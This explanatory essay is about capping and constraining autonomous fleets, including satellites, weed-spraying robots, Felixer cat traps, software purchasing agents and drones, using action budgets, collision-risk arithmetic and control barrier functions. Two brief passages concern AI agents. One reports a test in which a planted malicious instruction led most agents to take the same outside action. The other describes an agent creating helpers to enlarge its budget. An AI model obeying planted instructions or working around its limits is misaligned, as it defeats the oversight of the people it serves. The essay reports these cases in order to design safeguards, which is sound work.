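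*Starlink Constellation* (2026) independently checked SpaceX's count of avoidance manoeuvres. It used orbital data and found about 197 a day in five layers of the fleet, which is consistent with the roughly 275 a day SpaceX had reported for the whole fleet over a comparable period. The check is approximate because it counts any movement within a day of a sufficiently risky close approach as an avoidance manoeuvre.

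Hugh Lewis's worry is about the risk that remains after each manoeuvre, which he puts at roughly one in a million. If r is that residual risk and n is the number of manoeuvres, then

**chance of at least one collision = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−rn)**

This gives 30% for the year's 355,848 manoeuvres and the 63% already mentioned for a million. Lewis expects Starlink's lifetime total to reach a million as early as June 2027, and its annual total to pass a million by 2030.

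The answer depends heavily on r, and Lewis's value for r is higher than SpaceX's own trigger for a manoeuvre. *Orbital Debris in Earth Orbit* notes that operators choose their own target for the risk that remains after a manoeuvre. SpaceX's report mentions such a target but gives no number.

| Residual risk per manoeuvre | Chance of a collision in 355,848 manoeuvres | In a million |
|---|---|---|
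| One in a million (Lewis's rough figure) | 30% | 63% |
| 3 in 10 million (SpaceX's trigger) | 10% | 26% |
| 1 in 10 million | 3.5% | 9.5% |
| 3 in a billion (1% of the trigger) | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The last row uses an assumption from *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations* (Lewis, 2026) that manoeuvres cut the rate of destructive collisions to 1% of what it would be without them. Lewis calls this optimistic and says real performance is worse. Many encounters also start with a risk well above the trigger, so 1% of that risk would often be more than 3 in a billion.

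The estimated risk is higher when calculated for the whole fleet instead of a single manoeuvre. *An Orbital House of Cards* estimates that without manoeuvres, a Starlink satellite would collide with another tracked object about every six days, or some 61 times a year. If avoidance prevented 99% of those collisions, 0.6 a year would remain, which means a 46% chance of at least one in a given year. That is probably too high, because the six-day estimate assumes that satellites also stop holding their assigned positions, so it includes some collisions that ordinary station-keeping already prevents.

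#### What a collision probability measures

All these figures rest on calculated probabilities, which depend on how well people know where the two objects are. In a common approximation,

**collision probability ≈ (R² / 2σ²) × e^(−d² / 2σ²)**

where d is the predicted distance between the objects as they pass, R is their combined radius and σ is the uncertainty in their relative position. The table shows the result for two objects with a combined radius of 10 m and a predicted miss of 500 m.

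| Uncertainty σ | Calculated probability | Above SpaceX's trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 1 in 54 million | No |
| 350 m | 1 in 6,800 | Yes |
| 20 km | 1 in 8 million | No |

With good data, the satellite can safely stay where it is. With mediocre data, it moves, often unnecessarily, which Sgobba calls "dodging ghosts". With very poor data, the calculated risk falls again because the other object could be almost anywhere, so a low probability can result from poor data. SpaceX also applies criteria based on distance alone, which should catch some of these cases.

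The formula also gives wrong results if someone understates the uncertainty. SpaceX complains that some operators supply unrealistically small error estimates with their predicted trajectories. If an operator in the example reported an uncertainty of 100 m when it was actually 350 m, the software would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 8,000 and leave the satellite where it was.

When both orbits are well known, the remaining risk may be practically zero. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) calculates that with an uncertainty of 20 m, even a miss of 200 m carries a collision probability of only 2 × 10⁻²². Lewis's one in a million would then be far too high for most manoeuvres, and nearly all the danger would come from the few encounters with objects that are poorly tracked or move without warning.

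SpaceX's report lists 22 events in which a satellite did not reduce the collision risk as intended. In 19 of them the prediction for the other object was too poor or too late, and the other three followed an outage at Space-Track, the US military's service for sharing orbital data. According to Starlink, one of its satellites was due to pass about 9,000 m from another operator's satellite in late 2025, with a calculated collision probability of zero. Five hours before the encounter the other satellite manoeuvred, and the predicted distance fell to about 60 m. The other operator had not been sharing its satellite's planned path. Tom's Hardware reported another close pass in December 2025, when a newly launched satellite came within 200 m of a Starlink satellite. A SpaceX executive blamed missing trajectory data for that one too, and more accurate tracking could not have predicted either operator's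 decisions.

#### Independence and the clean record

The 30% figure also depends on manoeuvres failing independently, but the failures cluster. Half of the 22 came from three sources: five involved one badly tracked object, three involved satellites from a single launch, and three came from the Space-Track outage. Successful manoeuvres are also concentrated. Ten satellites made about one in 15 of all Starlink's manoeuvres, so a persistent error in the predicted path of any of them could affect more than 1,000 encounters. For the same average risk, clustering makes both a year with no collisions and a year with several more likely. Debris from a first collision would raise the risk further.

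No such collision had been reported when Lewis spoke to Space.com in July 2026, and he described one as still to come. The lack of a collision is weak evidence against his estimate. Starlink made 550,918 manoeuvres in the two years to May 2026. If the residual risk were exactly one in a million per manoeuvre, there would be a 58% chance of no collision in that period. By the rule of three, the absence of collisions shows only that the risk is below about 5 in a million.

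So neither 30% nor 0.1% is a measured risk, but zero is harder to defend than either. Lewis notes that national regulators typically count the risk of hitting a large object as zero for as long as a satellite can manoeuvre, and *Averting ‘Gravity’* says that many simulations assume perfect avoidance.

Some long-range predictions are more reliable because they are less specific. Lewis's paper examines whether a constellation is so large that debris from its own collisions would keep accumulating, without forecasting when any satellite will collide. It finds that nine of 16 existing or planned constellations exceed one of two critical sizes. Above the lower size, debris grows to a new, higher level, and above the upper size it grows without limit. SpaceX's proposed million-satellite data centre network exceeds the upper size whether Lewis assumes small satellites or much larger ones. For constellations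 close to a critical size, the result depends on the details. For example, two Eutelsat constellations combined exceed the upper size if each satellite works for five years but fall below it if each works for eight.

### Replanning over short horizons

If long forecasts are unreliable, a robot can avoid depending on them. It plans a week ahead, carries out only the first day of the plan, takes new measurements and plans again. Engineers call this receding-horizon control. In the wind example, an operator who measures every morning has an error of about 0.7 km/h by the next morning, rather than letting it grow to 8 km/h.

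SpaceX's arrangement with some other operators applies the same idea to collisions. When another satellite passes through Starlink's orbits, its operator is responsible for avoiding a collision at first, and SpaceX takes over closer to the encounter. If that operator doesn't move its satellite, or moves it too little, SpaceX can still act on newer data.

Replanning only works if the news arrives in time to respond, and in most of the 22 Starlink events it came too late. Replanning is also harder when several fleets do it at once, because one fleet's manoeuvre can prompt another's, although Oktenli does not think a long chain of manoeuvres is inevitable. *Averting 'Gravity'* cites work by Chen and colleagues, based on Starlink data, showing that manoeuvres can also cascade within a single large constellation.

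Slow damage is harder to deal with. As with the firebreaks, each week's plan can look harmless while the total does lasting harm. The operator therefore has to keep a running total across plans, which helps only if somebody knows what to count.

### Adaptive management

Ecologists developed adaptive management in the 1970s for fisheries, forests and other systems they could not predict well enough to manage by a fixed plan. Managers treat each intervention as a test. They write down what they expect to happen, leave some areas untreated for comparison, and decide beforehand which results would make them change the plan.

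An operator might, for instance, let its robots spray an invasive grass in six of an island's 12 valleys. It might predict that native seedlings there will increase by a tenth within a year, and commit to stopping if they fall 20% below the number in the unsprayed valleys. Without the comparison, a drought could look like damage from the herbicide, or a wet year could hide that damage. Setting the 20% limit in advance also matters, because people who have invested in a project can usually find a reason to continue.

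Six valleys are too few to reveal uncommon harm. If all six stay healthy, the operator can be 95% confident only that spraying damages fewer than about 39% of valleys. If the harm is irreversible, as when the robots poison the island's last breeding colony, the trigger does not help even when it works as planned.

The worst case is harm that appears after the review. Suppose the herbicide also kills old trees, but they show no symptoms for 18 months. The operator sprays 100 hectares, reviews the results every six months and doubles the area after each clean review. It sprays another 200 hectares at month 6 and 400 at month 12. When the first trees start to die at month 18, the robots have already treated 700 hectares. If the operator had waited 18 months before expanding, they would have treated only 100 hectares.

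More frequent reviews would make this worse. If the same doubling happened every three months, the robots would have treated 6,300 hectares by month 18, with a clean review before each expansion. An operator should therefore wait to expand until the slowest harm it considers plausible has had time to appear, or find an earlier sign of that harm, such as herbicide in the trees' roots. Both remedies work only for harms that someone has anticipated.

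Low orbit is difficult to manage adaptively because there is no second, untouched orbit for comparison. A collision is a poor trigger for restricting launches because by then the debris is already spreading. The number of avoidance manoeuvres would be a better trigger. Sgobba wants companies to tell regulators, before approval, how many manoeuvres a planned constellation will need each year. A regulator could then compare the forecast with the actual count as the fleet grows, and stop further launches if the count far exceeded the forecast. The count measures the danger only indirectly, and an operator could lower it by moving satellites less often, so the regulator would also have to set the level of collision risk at which satellites must manoeuvre.

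## Limiting how much a fleet may do before people review it

An operator can tie reviews to how much the robots have done, using the rate limits and action budgets introduced with the exposure sum. Either kind of limit gives the robots rate-limited autonomy, meaning that they act without asking anyone until they reach the limit. A review every six months does not limit damage by itself, because a busy fleet can do far more in that time than a quiet one.

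### Token buckets

Computer networks have long used a method called the token bucket to stop one user from flooding a connection. An operator can use it for robots too. Each robot keeps a counter, which is easiest to picture as a bucket of tokens:

1. The bucket starts full, with B tokens.
2. The robot spends one token on each action.
3. The software adds r tokens a day and discards any that do not fit.
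4. When the bucket is empty, the robot waits for a new token or asks a person.

A robot acts most often if it empties the full bucket and then spends every new token as it arrives, so

**actions by one robot in t days ≤ B + r × t**

Suppose that 50 robots spray weeds, each with B = 5 and r = 2 a day. In three days each robot can spray at most 5 + 2 × 3 = 11 plants, and the fleet at most 550. Without a limit, the fleet would spray 22,500 plants in the same three days if each robot sprayed 150 a day.

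The bucket size B limits bursts, so a robot that has been idle for a week can spray five plants in quick succession but not 14. The refill rate r limits the long-run pace. Neither caps the total, so over a year the same fleet could spray 36,750 plants. To cap the total, the operator needs an action budget, which is a token bucket that has r set to zero and that only a person can refill.

Small software details can weaken the limit. If a robot's bucket refills completely whenever the robot restarts, and all 50 robots restart each morning, they can spray 1,050 plants in three days instead of 550. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) addresses a similar loophole in a token-bucket design for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for an owner. An agent that creates helpers must share its budget with them, so it can't get a larger allowance by creating more.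 Any request that the budget can't cover goes to the owner.

The design also makes repeated requests more expensive. It multiplies the price of each request by

**1 + λ × (the sum, over earlier requests, of 2^(−age ÷ half-life))**

where λ sets how steeply the price rises. With λ = 0.5, a request that comes straight after four others costs three times the normal price. After one half-life without further requests, the price falls to twice the normal one. Refused requests count as well. On a robot, such a rule would quickly slow down a faulty camera that reported a weed every few seconds, while hardly affecting a robot that found weeds at a normal pace.

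### One cap for each robot or one for the fleet

Limits on individual robots do not limit the fleet's total activity unless someone also controls the number of robots. If the operator buys another 50 sprayers with the same settings, the fleet's three-day maximum doubles to 1,100.

In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated this problem with software agents that buy supplies for a company. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000 and had its own rate limit, and the company could tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable losses. Then a price alert gave every agent a reason to buy at the same time. Losses stayed within the company's limit with 10 agents, but averaged 2.4 times the limit with 50 and 48 times the limit with 1,000, although no agent broke its own rules. When all the agents shared one budget, losses stayed at about half the limit for every fleet size.

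Mohammadi also tried a circuit breaker, which halts the fleet once observed losses reach the limit. It worked almost perfectly when losses were reported instantly, but when reports were delayed by as long as the burst of buying lasted, losses reached 2.2 times the limit. A robot operator who looks at photographs once a month would also learn of damage late, so it is safer to subtract from the budget before each action than to add up the damage afterwards.

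The simulation used invented prices and demand, so its multiples do not apply to robots. However, its assumption that agents react together has some support. In a public set of test runs, one malicious instruction, planted where different agents would read it, led an average of 84% of them to take the same outside action.

A shared budget is harder to run in the field because each robot needs a current count of what the others have used. Suppose the operator wants the 50 sprayers to treat no more than 300 plants in three days. It could allot six treatments to each robot in advance, which requires no communication. But if most of the weeds grow near ten of the robots, those ten can treat only 60 plants, and most of the other 240 treatments may go unused. With a central counter and a radio link, the ten robots could use all 300 treatments, but a single faulty robot could also use them all.

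A compromise is to give each robot three tokens of its own and hold the other 150 centrally, with a limit on how many any one robot may draw. A robot that loses its link can still use its own three. The fleet can't use more than 300 tokens as long as the central counter never issues the same token twice.

### Limits on the Felixer

The Felixer has a physical action budget, because someone has to drive out and reload it after it has used its 20 cartridges. A fault in the recognition software might corrupt a counter running on the same computer, but it cannot create more cartridges.

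Other limits apply before the first shot. The permit for the early Australian trials already required the two-week trial without poison described earlier. For *Felixer™ grooming trap trial, 2020–23*, Wayne, Chambers and colleagues (2023) tested the device in Western Australia on penned numbats (small threatened marsupials) and then ran it in the forest taking only photographs. They also needed an ethics committee's approval, a health department permit and authorisations for three named people to possess 1080.

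Twenty fully loaded Felixers can fire 20 times each, or 400 times in total, before anyone reloads them. If 5% of firings are wrong and the errors are independent, the group sprays about 20 animals by mistake. With a common-cause failure, such as an update that reverses the test for a cat, all 400 firings could be wrong. The limit of 400 holds in both cases, and the operator can calculate it without knowing the error rate.

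Counts from the main South Australian trial show how such a failure might have unfolded. In *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats*, Moseby, McGregor and Read recorded 1,067 passes, including those by vehicles and people, in front of 20 boxes over 41 days. If every box had fired at everything that passed, there would have been 382 firings and 16 boxes would have run out of cartridges. The busiest box would have been empty in about four days, while some quiet ones would have kept firing until the trial ended.

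The boxes fired only 33 times, and none fired more than six. Loading ten cartridges in each would have cut the worst case from 400 firings to 200 without weakening the cat control. At that trial's average pace, a full magazine would last more than 16 months, so reviews would not happen very often if people came only when a magazine ran out. The operator also needs a time limit, such as a monthly visit.

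Loading fewer cartridges has a drawback if the Felixer does not count them. *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps* (Pedler, Read and colleagues, 2024) reports on a longer trial in Sturt National Park, New South Wales. In 18 cases, a Felixer made its loud firing noise but released no poison because staff had loaded too few cartridges. One cat that experienced this wore a tracking collar for another nine months and often came near Felixers, but none photographed it again. A robot that reaches its limit should stop trying to act, because firing without effect can teach animals to avoid it.

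### Results of the Felixer trials

Felixer boxes fired 33 times in a fenced 2,600-hectare paddock in South Australia, each time at a cat, and did not fire at any of the 1,024 other animals, people and objects that passed. Moseby and colleagues estimated that the paddock's cat population, initially about 48, fell by nearly two-thirds in six weeks. Detections on separate cameras fell by only about 40%. Cat numbers did not change noticeably in a neighbouring paddock without Felixers, so the boxes probably caused the decline.

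The clean record says little about animals that did not live there. In Tasmania, Rickards, Read and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?*, ran Felixers without poison at wild sites and in two wildlife sanctuaries, and included some data from New South Wales. They recorded 4,376 passes by animals they could identify. The boxes marked 48% of passing cats as targets, along with a good many native animals:

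| Species | Passes | Wrongly marked as targets |
|---|---|---|
| Tasmanian devil | 528 | 23.10% |
| Common wombat | 25 | 12% |
| Eastern grey kangaroo | 45 | 6.66% |
| Tasmanian pademelon | 329 | 1.82% |
| Bennett's wallaby | 896 | About 1% |
| Spotted-tailed quoll | 507 | 0.19% |
| Eastern quoll | 154 | 0% |

The wombat figure rests on three errors in 25 passes, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. The devil figure is much more certain. Devils resemble cats in size, shape and gait, and the boxes ran almost entirely in a less cautious mode. Quolls' short legs and bounding run distinguish them from a walking cat, though they too had seemed at high risk before the study.

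Not every animal that a Felixer sprays by mistake would die. Based on the lethal doses that Rickards and colleagues list, the 8 mg of 1080 in one cartridge would kill half of the 1.9 kg devils that swallowed all of it. Adult devils weigh several times as much, so the danger is mainly to young ones. The same dose would kill half of eastern grey kangaroos weighing about 28 kg. Pedler and colleagues calculate that it would take ten cartridges to kill a 25 kg red kangaroo, the species their boxes hit most often by mistake. An operator could therefore accept some misfires at kangaroos in Sturt National Park that would be unacceptable in Tasmania.

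The Sturt trial was the longest, with up to nine boxes over 30 months and 4,642 trap nights (one trap night is one box available for one night). The boxes fired at 292 of the 1,144 cats that passed, with rates from 20.3% to 43.9% depending on the model and its settings. They also fired once at a fox, which is a permitted target, and 11 times by mistake, at nine kangaroos, a bilby and a tumbleweed. The boxes fired at fewer than one in 1,000 of the non-targets that passed, but these mistakes made up 3.6% of all firings, not far below the 5% in the calculation above.

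Much of the variation came from the choice between two modes. Conservative mode requires a closer match to a cat before firing than standard mode does.

| Trial and mode | Cats targeted | Other animals targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Sturt, conservative | 20–23% | 0.41% of kangaroo passes |
| Sturt, standard | 40–43% | 2.25% of kangaroo passes |
| Western Australia, conservative | 31% | 0.02% of all detections |
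| Western Australia, standard | 42% | 0.7% of all detections |

The parks service allowed only conservative mode in Sturt for the first 24 months and then permitted standard mode. This is a sensible way to let a robot do more, because the cautious period produces evidence about the site. But the manufacturer issued 11 software upgrades during the trial, roughly one every three months, so by the end of the cautious period the boxes were no longer running the software they had started with. After each upgrade, an operator could return the box to photo-only mode for a while, or load only a few cartridges until someone had checked its first firings.

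The trials also show that an "autonomous" trap still needs a lot of human work. In Sturt, faults put the Felixers out of action for an average of 15% to 18% of available nights, depending on the model, and every one went back to the manufacturer at least once. Pedler and colleagues recommend Felixers for high-value sites with enough trained staff to look after them. Removing each cat cost between 274 and 597 Australian dollars, about the same as using a professional shooter. A smaller action budget would add visits and raise that cost, unless staff could do the reviews on visits they already had to make.

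Even a trap that targets accurately may not reduce the number of cats. Wayne and colleagues placed up to eight Felixers in each of four unfenced forest areas of about 14,000 hectares. The Felixers targeted between four and 17 cats per trial, but cat detections fell significantly in only one of the four areas compared with an area left alone. New cats can move in quickly where there is no fence. The two-thirds reduction in South Australia also took about one Felixer per 130 hectares, roughly 13 times the density in the forest.

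### Deriving a cap from ecology

Twenty cartridges is a convenient number for the manufacturer, with no particular connection to what an ecosystem can withstand. Wildlife managers have a formula that starts from the animals. Under the Marine Mammal Protection Act, US regulators calculate how many whales, seals or dolphins people can kill each year, mostly by accident in fishing gear, without preventing a population from recovering:

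**potential biological removal = minimum population × half the maximum growth rate × recovery factor**

The minimum population is a deliberately low estimate, so a poor survey leads to a smaller cap. The maximum growth rate is how fast the population could grow in ideal conditions, and regulators use half of it because real conditions are worse. The recovery factor runs from 0.1 to 1 and is lowest for endangered populations. For a population of at least 1,000 that could grow by 4% a year, with a recovery factor of 0.5, the cap is

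**1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 10 deaths a year**

This limit covers deaths from all human causes. Suppose the formula suits a rare marsupial living near 20 Felixers and allows ten deaths a year. If cars already kill four of the animals a year, the Felixers may kill six. If 5% of firings hit the marsupial and every hit is fatal, the Felixers together may fire 6 ÷ 0.05 = 120 times a year.

But that cap relies on the 5% being right. If a shared fault made the boxes fire at the marsupial every time, 120 firings would kill 120 animals. To keep within six deaths even then, the operator could allow only six firings at a time, and six more after someone had looked at the photographs. At the pace of the South Australian trial, the boxes would use six firings in about a week, so the reviews would be manageable. If they started firing at everything that passed, they would use the six in less than six hours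 and then stop. An action budget therefore stops a fleet sooner when a fault makes it act more often, which a weekly inspection can't do.

If the photographs show that some of the six firings hit marsupials, the operator has to subtract those deaths from the year's allowance before renewing the budget. The operator also cannot divide six firings among 20 boxes in advance, so the boxes would need a shared counter or the operator would have to arm only a few at a time.

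The formula treats all deaths alike, although losing ten breeding females may do more harm than losing ten old males. It also requires someone to count the deaths. In Sturt, six collared cats sprayed by Felixers travelled 230 to 700 metres before they died. Three had no visible gel on their fur, so it took laboratory tests to detect the poison. For a trap, it is more reliable to count firings and assume that each wrong one is fatal.

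Wildlife law can also require a review when harm exceeds a set amount. When a US federal agency's project may harm a species protected by the Endangered Species Act, government biologists can specify how much incidental "take" they expect. Take includes killing, injuring and capturing animals. If the project exceeds the expected amount, the agency must immediately reopen its consultation with the biologists and can lose its legal protection for any further harm.

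A legal review may take months, and a fleet could do a great deal of damage in that time. An operator should therefore set the robots' own limit below the permitted take, so that they stop before the project breaks the law.

### Limits proposed for weapons

The debate over autonomous weapons has produced a similar list of limits for a similar reason. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) point out that events in the environment trigger such a weapon, so the person who switches it on does not know exactly what it will attack, or when, or where. Someone who arms a Felixer and drives away is in the same position.

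One proposal for autonomous weapons would limit the types of target, the area and duration of operation, and the weapon's effects, including how many munitions it can deliver. The proposal would also add fail-safes, such as a function that deactivates the weapon if it malfunctions or leaves its permitted area. These limits would complement human supervision and control over who and what is in the area.

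Duration gets particular attention because civilians may arrive or soldiers may surrender while the weapon is active. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that systems operating for long periods need tighter limits on targets and area, and better fail-safes, than systems that run briefly. A year without an accident is some evidence that the robots work, and an operator might be inclined to relax the limits because of it, but the surroundings may have changed in the meantime.

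By this standard, other limits make up for the Felixer's long deployments. It stays in one place, sprays no further than about four metres, targets only cats and foxes, and has 20 shots. The 20-shot limit would be a much weaker safeguard if the sprayer were on wheels, because it could fire them in places nobody had surveyed. The Felixer also can't distinguish a pet cat from a feral one, so the operator has to keep it away from houses.

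Diplomats have also considered a cap on the number of attacks. A draft by the UN's group of governmental experts, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), would have states restrict the scale of an operation, including its duration, its area and the number of engagements a weapon can carry out autonomously. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported in September 2026 that 128 countries had agreed on a text, which was not yet public. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that in November governments gave the experts two years to develop an international instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The cap on engagements is still a proposal without legal force.

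### Tightening the limits when something looks wrong

A fixed cap that is low enough for a robot with a failing camera will hold back all the healthy robots. An alternative is to let a robot act freely while its checks give normal results and reduce its authority when they do not, much as Oktenli's "authority contraction" would do for satellites.

In *Managed Autonomy at Runtime*, Ramaswamy and Wang (2026) tested such a scheme on a simulated assembly cell with three robot arms. Their software has five "gears", for activities such as observing, planning and executing, which determine what a robot may do at a given moment. A second layer above the gears tracks the condition of the whole group and how much outside control it needs. They ran 10,000 randomised episodes, basing the size of the simulated faults on measurements of how real robot arms lose accuracy. The system detected 99.6% of anomalies,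 compared with 2.1% for a version that treated each robot on its own, and detected them 3.5 times as fast.

The gap is so wide partly because the comparison system detected almost nothing. A factory cell is also an easier setting than an island, since engineers know exactly where each arm should be, while nobody can describe as exactly what a healthy meadow should look like to a spraying robot. A system that finds faults by comparing robots with one another may also miss a fault they all share, which is the case that matters most in a fleet.

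Operators could combine graded authority with token buckets by changing the refill rate. For instance, a sprayer might gain two tokens a day in normal conditions, one every two days if its camera and laser rangefinder disagree, and none after a confirmed error. The software also has to remove tokens the robot has already saved. If it only stopped the refill, 50 robots with full buckets could still spray 250 plants.

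The software can tighten the limits by itself, because a false alarm usually results only in some lost work. A person should approve loosening them again. Otherwise, a robot with an intermittent fault could regain its full allowance every time the fault briefly disappeared.

### Single disasters, thresholds and emergencies

A cap is useful when harm comes from many small errors, but it gives no protection when a single act can cause a disaster. For example, if a robot operates a gate between a river full of invasive fish and a lake that has none, even a limit of one opening a year would let the fish in.

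One solution is to require more tokens for more dangerous acts. Mohammadi's budget works this way, deducting for each act an estimate of the loss that would remain after any attempt to repair it. If spraying a weed uses one token, opening the gate uses 1,000 and the bucket holds at most five, the robot can never open the gate without a person's approval.

The prices have to be roughly right, and setting them too low is worse than setting them too high. When Mohammadi set them at half their correct level, the fleet exceeded its limit in 32% of runs without any warning. Setting them four times too high blocked 95% of the proposed spending, which was costly but easy to notice. An operator who is unsure should therefore set them high. Even correct prices failed in 59% of runs when the event that made the agents buy also made their losses harder to recover. A drought could cause the same failure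 in a robot fleet if it led the robots to spray more and made it harder for the sprayed meadow to regrow.

Thresholds cause a different problem, because a steady rate can lead to a large total. If damage heals after a while, the amount present at any time settles at about

**standing damage = rate of damage × recovery time**

In the firebreak example, a cleared patch takes three years to regrow, so robots that clear ten patches a year will keep about 30 bare. If the area can tolerate only 24 bare patches, the cap has to be eight a year. When the damage is permanent, as when a species dies out, no constant rate is safe forever, so the operator needs a limit on the lifetime total that does not reset with each review.

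The harm also depends on where the robots act. The 550 sprayings in the first example might do no lasting harm if spread over an island, but could ruin a single meadow if all done there. The operator could give each meadow a bucket too, so that a robot needs a token from both its own bucket and the meadow's before it sprays.

A low cap can do harm when the work is effective only above some threshold. Wayne and colleagues cite a model of feral cats on Kangaroo Island, off South Australia, in which removing 35% of the cats each year would reduce the population to a tenth of its size in ten years. A cap that let the traps kill only a few per cent might achieve nothing, because the remaining cats would breed and replace those killed, while native animals would still face the risk of misfires. In that case it would be better to raise the cap, with stronger safeguards, or to leave the traps switched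 off.

The strongest case against a hard limit is that it could block urgent protective acts. Starlink satellites average roughly 40 avoidance manoeuvres a year, but the ten busiest made more than 1,000 each. Even a cap at ten times the average would have stopped those ten from making further manoeuvres, although they had the most close encounters. A satellite that has used up its allowance can't wait for a person to renew it when a collision is an hour away.

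Operators should still count these protective acts. An unusually high number can mean that the surroundings have become more dangerous or that a sensor is reporting dangers that don't exist. In either case, people should review the cause while the robot continues to protect itself and others.

Any exemption can become a loophole, especially if the robot decides what is urgent. As a partial answer, Mohammadi suggests letting an authority approve acts that exceed the ordinary budget from a separate account, which has its own limit and a record that auditors can check. A satellite operator could charge avoidance manoeuvres to such an account but let it go into deficit, which would alert people on the ground without preventing the next manoeuvre.

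## Writing environmental limits into the robots' control systems

A robot that obeys a cap on how many weeds it may spray can still drive over a nest on the way, so the operator also needs environmental constraints. Permits and laws protect places and species in language that a control system cannot apply directly. Engineers have to translate these protections into rules that a machine can check, and each step of the translation loses some of the original meaning.

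### From a permit to a motor command

Suppose the permit for the weed-spraying robots on the hypothetical island includes the condition "keep 50 m from an occupied nest".

| Step | What the robot ends up with | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Legal wording | Keep 50 m from an occupied nest | Some birds tolerate less than others |
| Measurable quantity | Horizontal distance to each nest on a list | Noise, and whether the bird can see the robot |
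| Threshold | 58 m, including 8 m for position errors | Harm that grows gradually as the robot approaches |
| Sensor | Satellite positioning for the robot, a camera survey for the nests | Nests that the survey missed |
| Check | Ten comparisons a second with every listed nest | Nests that birds built after the survey |
| Enforced response | Slow down, turn aside or stop | The response itself may frighten the bird |

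The permit's wording already simplifies the harm it is meant to prevent. US law, for example, forbids people to disturb bald eagles, which the regulations define as bothering a bird enough to be likely to injure it, reduce its breeding or make it abandon its nest. Federal guidelines turn this into recommended distances of 330 or 660 feet (about 100 or 200 m) for many kinds of work, depending partly on whether the birds can see the work. A robot can measure its distance from a nest but not the likelihood that a bird will abandon it, so it may drive birds away even when it keeps the recommended distance, and coming closer may sometimes do no harm.

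"Occupied" is harder to define in software than "50 m". A parent bird may leave its eggs for half an hour to feed. If a camera records no bird at the nest during that time and the software removes the nest from the list of occupied nests, the eggs lose their protection. It is safer to treat every nest as occupied until several visits in a row have found no sign of use, although this closes some ground the robots could have worked.

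Allowing for position errors also increases the area closed to robots. If the robot's position can be wrong by 3 m and the nest's by 5 m, the software has to keep the robot 58 m away to guarantee a distance of 50 m. This makes the closed area around each nest about 35% larger.

The survey may well be the weakest step, because even if every later step works perfectly, none can protect a nest that is not on the list. If the island has 20 occupied nests and the survey has a 90% chance of finding each one, it will miss two on average and has only a 12% chance of finding them all. A second survey would raise that chance to 82% if its misses were independent of the first's, but a nest under dense leaves will probably be hidden both times.

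### Control barrier functions

The simplest enforced response is to stop at the limit, which fails if the robot is moving too fast to stop there. *Control Barrier Functions* describes a method that slows the robot down as it gets closer. Engineers choose a quantity h that is positive while the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For the nest, leaving out the 8 m margin to keep the numbers simple,

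**h = distance to the nest − 50 m**

The software then accepts only commands for which

**dh/dt ≥ −γh**

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and γ sets how quickly the robot may use up the distance it has left. If γ is 0.1 per second, the robot may use up at most a tenth of that distance per second.

| Distance to the nest | h | Fastest permitted approach |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 100 m | 10 m/s |
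| 70 m | 20 m | 2 m/s |
| 55 m | 5 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 50 m | 0 | None |
| 40 m | −10 m | None, and the robot must retreat at 1 m/s or more |

A robot that starts 70 m away and always approaches at the highest permitted speed will be 57.4 m away after 10 seconds and 51 m after 30. In theory, it never reaches 50 m.

The idea goes back to a theorem that Mitio Nagumo published in the 1940s, which restricts movement only at the boundary. Some later versions did not let h fall at all, so a robot 200 m from the nest could not move to 199 m. The modern condition avoids this by letting h fall, but more slowly as the robot nears the limit.

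The condition does not tell the robot where to go. An ordinary planning program proposes a command, and a second program, called a safety filter, picks the permitted command closest to it:

**minimise |command − planned command|², subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh**

Suppose the robot is 55 m from the nest and plans to move towards it at 0.8 m/s and sideways at 0.6 m/s. The filter reduces the approach speed to 0.5 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the robot curves around the nest. The filter doesn't change a plan that already meets the condition.

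Researchers tested such a filter on a rebuilt Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that falls over if nothing balances it. They set a limit of 15 degrees from upright and commanded the machine to lean further. It stayed within the limit only with the filter on. When kicked, it fell over unless the filter was on. The calculation took an average of 0.4 milliseconds on a small onboard computer, so a field robot could probably run such a filter too.

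### What the proof assumes

The method comes with a mathematical proof that any robot starting within the limit will stay within it. The proof depends on its assumptions, all of which will be harder to satisfy on an island.

One assumption is that the engineers' model of the robot's movement is correct. Suppose the model leaves out a steady 1 m/s wind that blows a light drone towards the nest. The drone could drift past the limit until it is 40 m from the nest, where the filter commands a 1 m/s retreat that balances the wind. The filter still has an advantage over a rule that applies only at the boundary, because it pushes back harder the further the drone drifts.

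Good sensing is frequent as well as accurate. If the software checked the distance only every 15 seconds, a robot approaching at the permitted 2 m/s from 70 m would be 40 m away at the next check. With γ at 0.1 per second, the checks have to be less than 10 seconds apart, and in practice much less.

The motors and brakes must also be strong enough to carry out the filter's commands. If the engineers set γ to 1 per second, a drone could fly at 10 m/s until it was 60 m from the nest. A drone that can slow down by only 2 m/s each second needs 25 m to stop from that speed, so it would end up 35 m from the nest. Engineers can prevent this by including the braking distance in h:

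**h = distance − 50 m − speed² / (2 × braking deceleration)**

The drone then has to be at least 75 m away to fly at 10 m/s. *Control Barrier Functions* uses a similar term to keep small robots within a lane. Limiting the Segway's angle alone was not enough because its motors had a maximum voltage. The researchers had to calculate the safe region on a grid of 75 speeds, 75 angles and 75 rates of tilting, or about 420,000 points. A robot with six such variables would need about 178 billion points, so engineers often settle for a smaller safe region that they can compute.

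Finally, the constraints must not conflict. If a survey finds two new nests 60 m apart and a robot is halfway between them, the filter requires it to retreat from each at 2 m/s or more. Moving away from one means moving towards the other, so no command satisfies both. Notomista (2023), in *Design of robotic swarms for long-term environmental monitoring*, argues that constraints are easier to combine than goals, because it is unclear whether to add goals or multiply them, while constraints can only be combined by enforcing them all. He also asks whether there will always be a command that satisfies them all.

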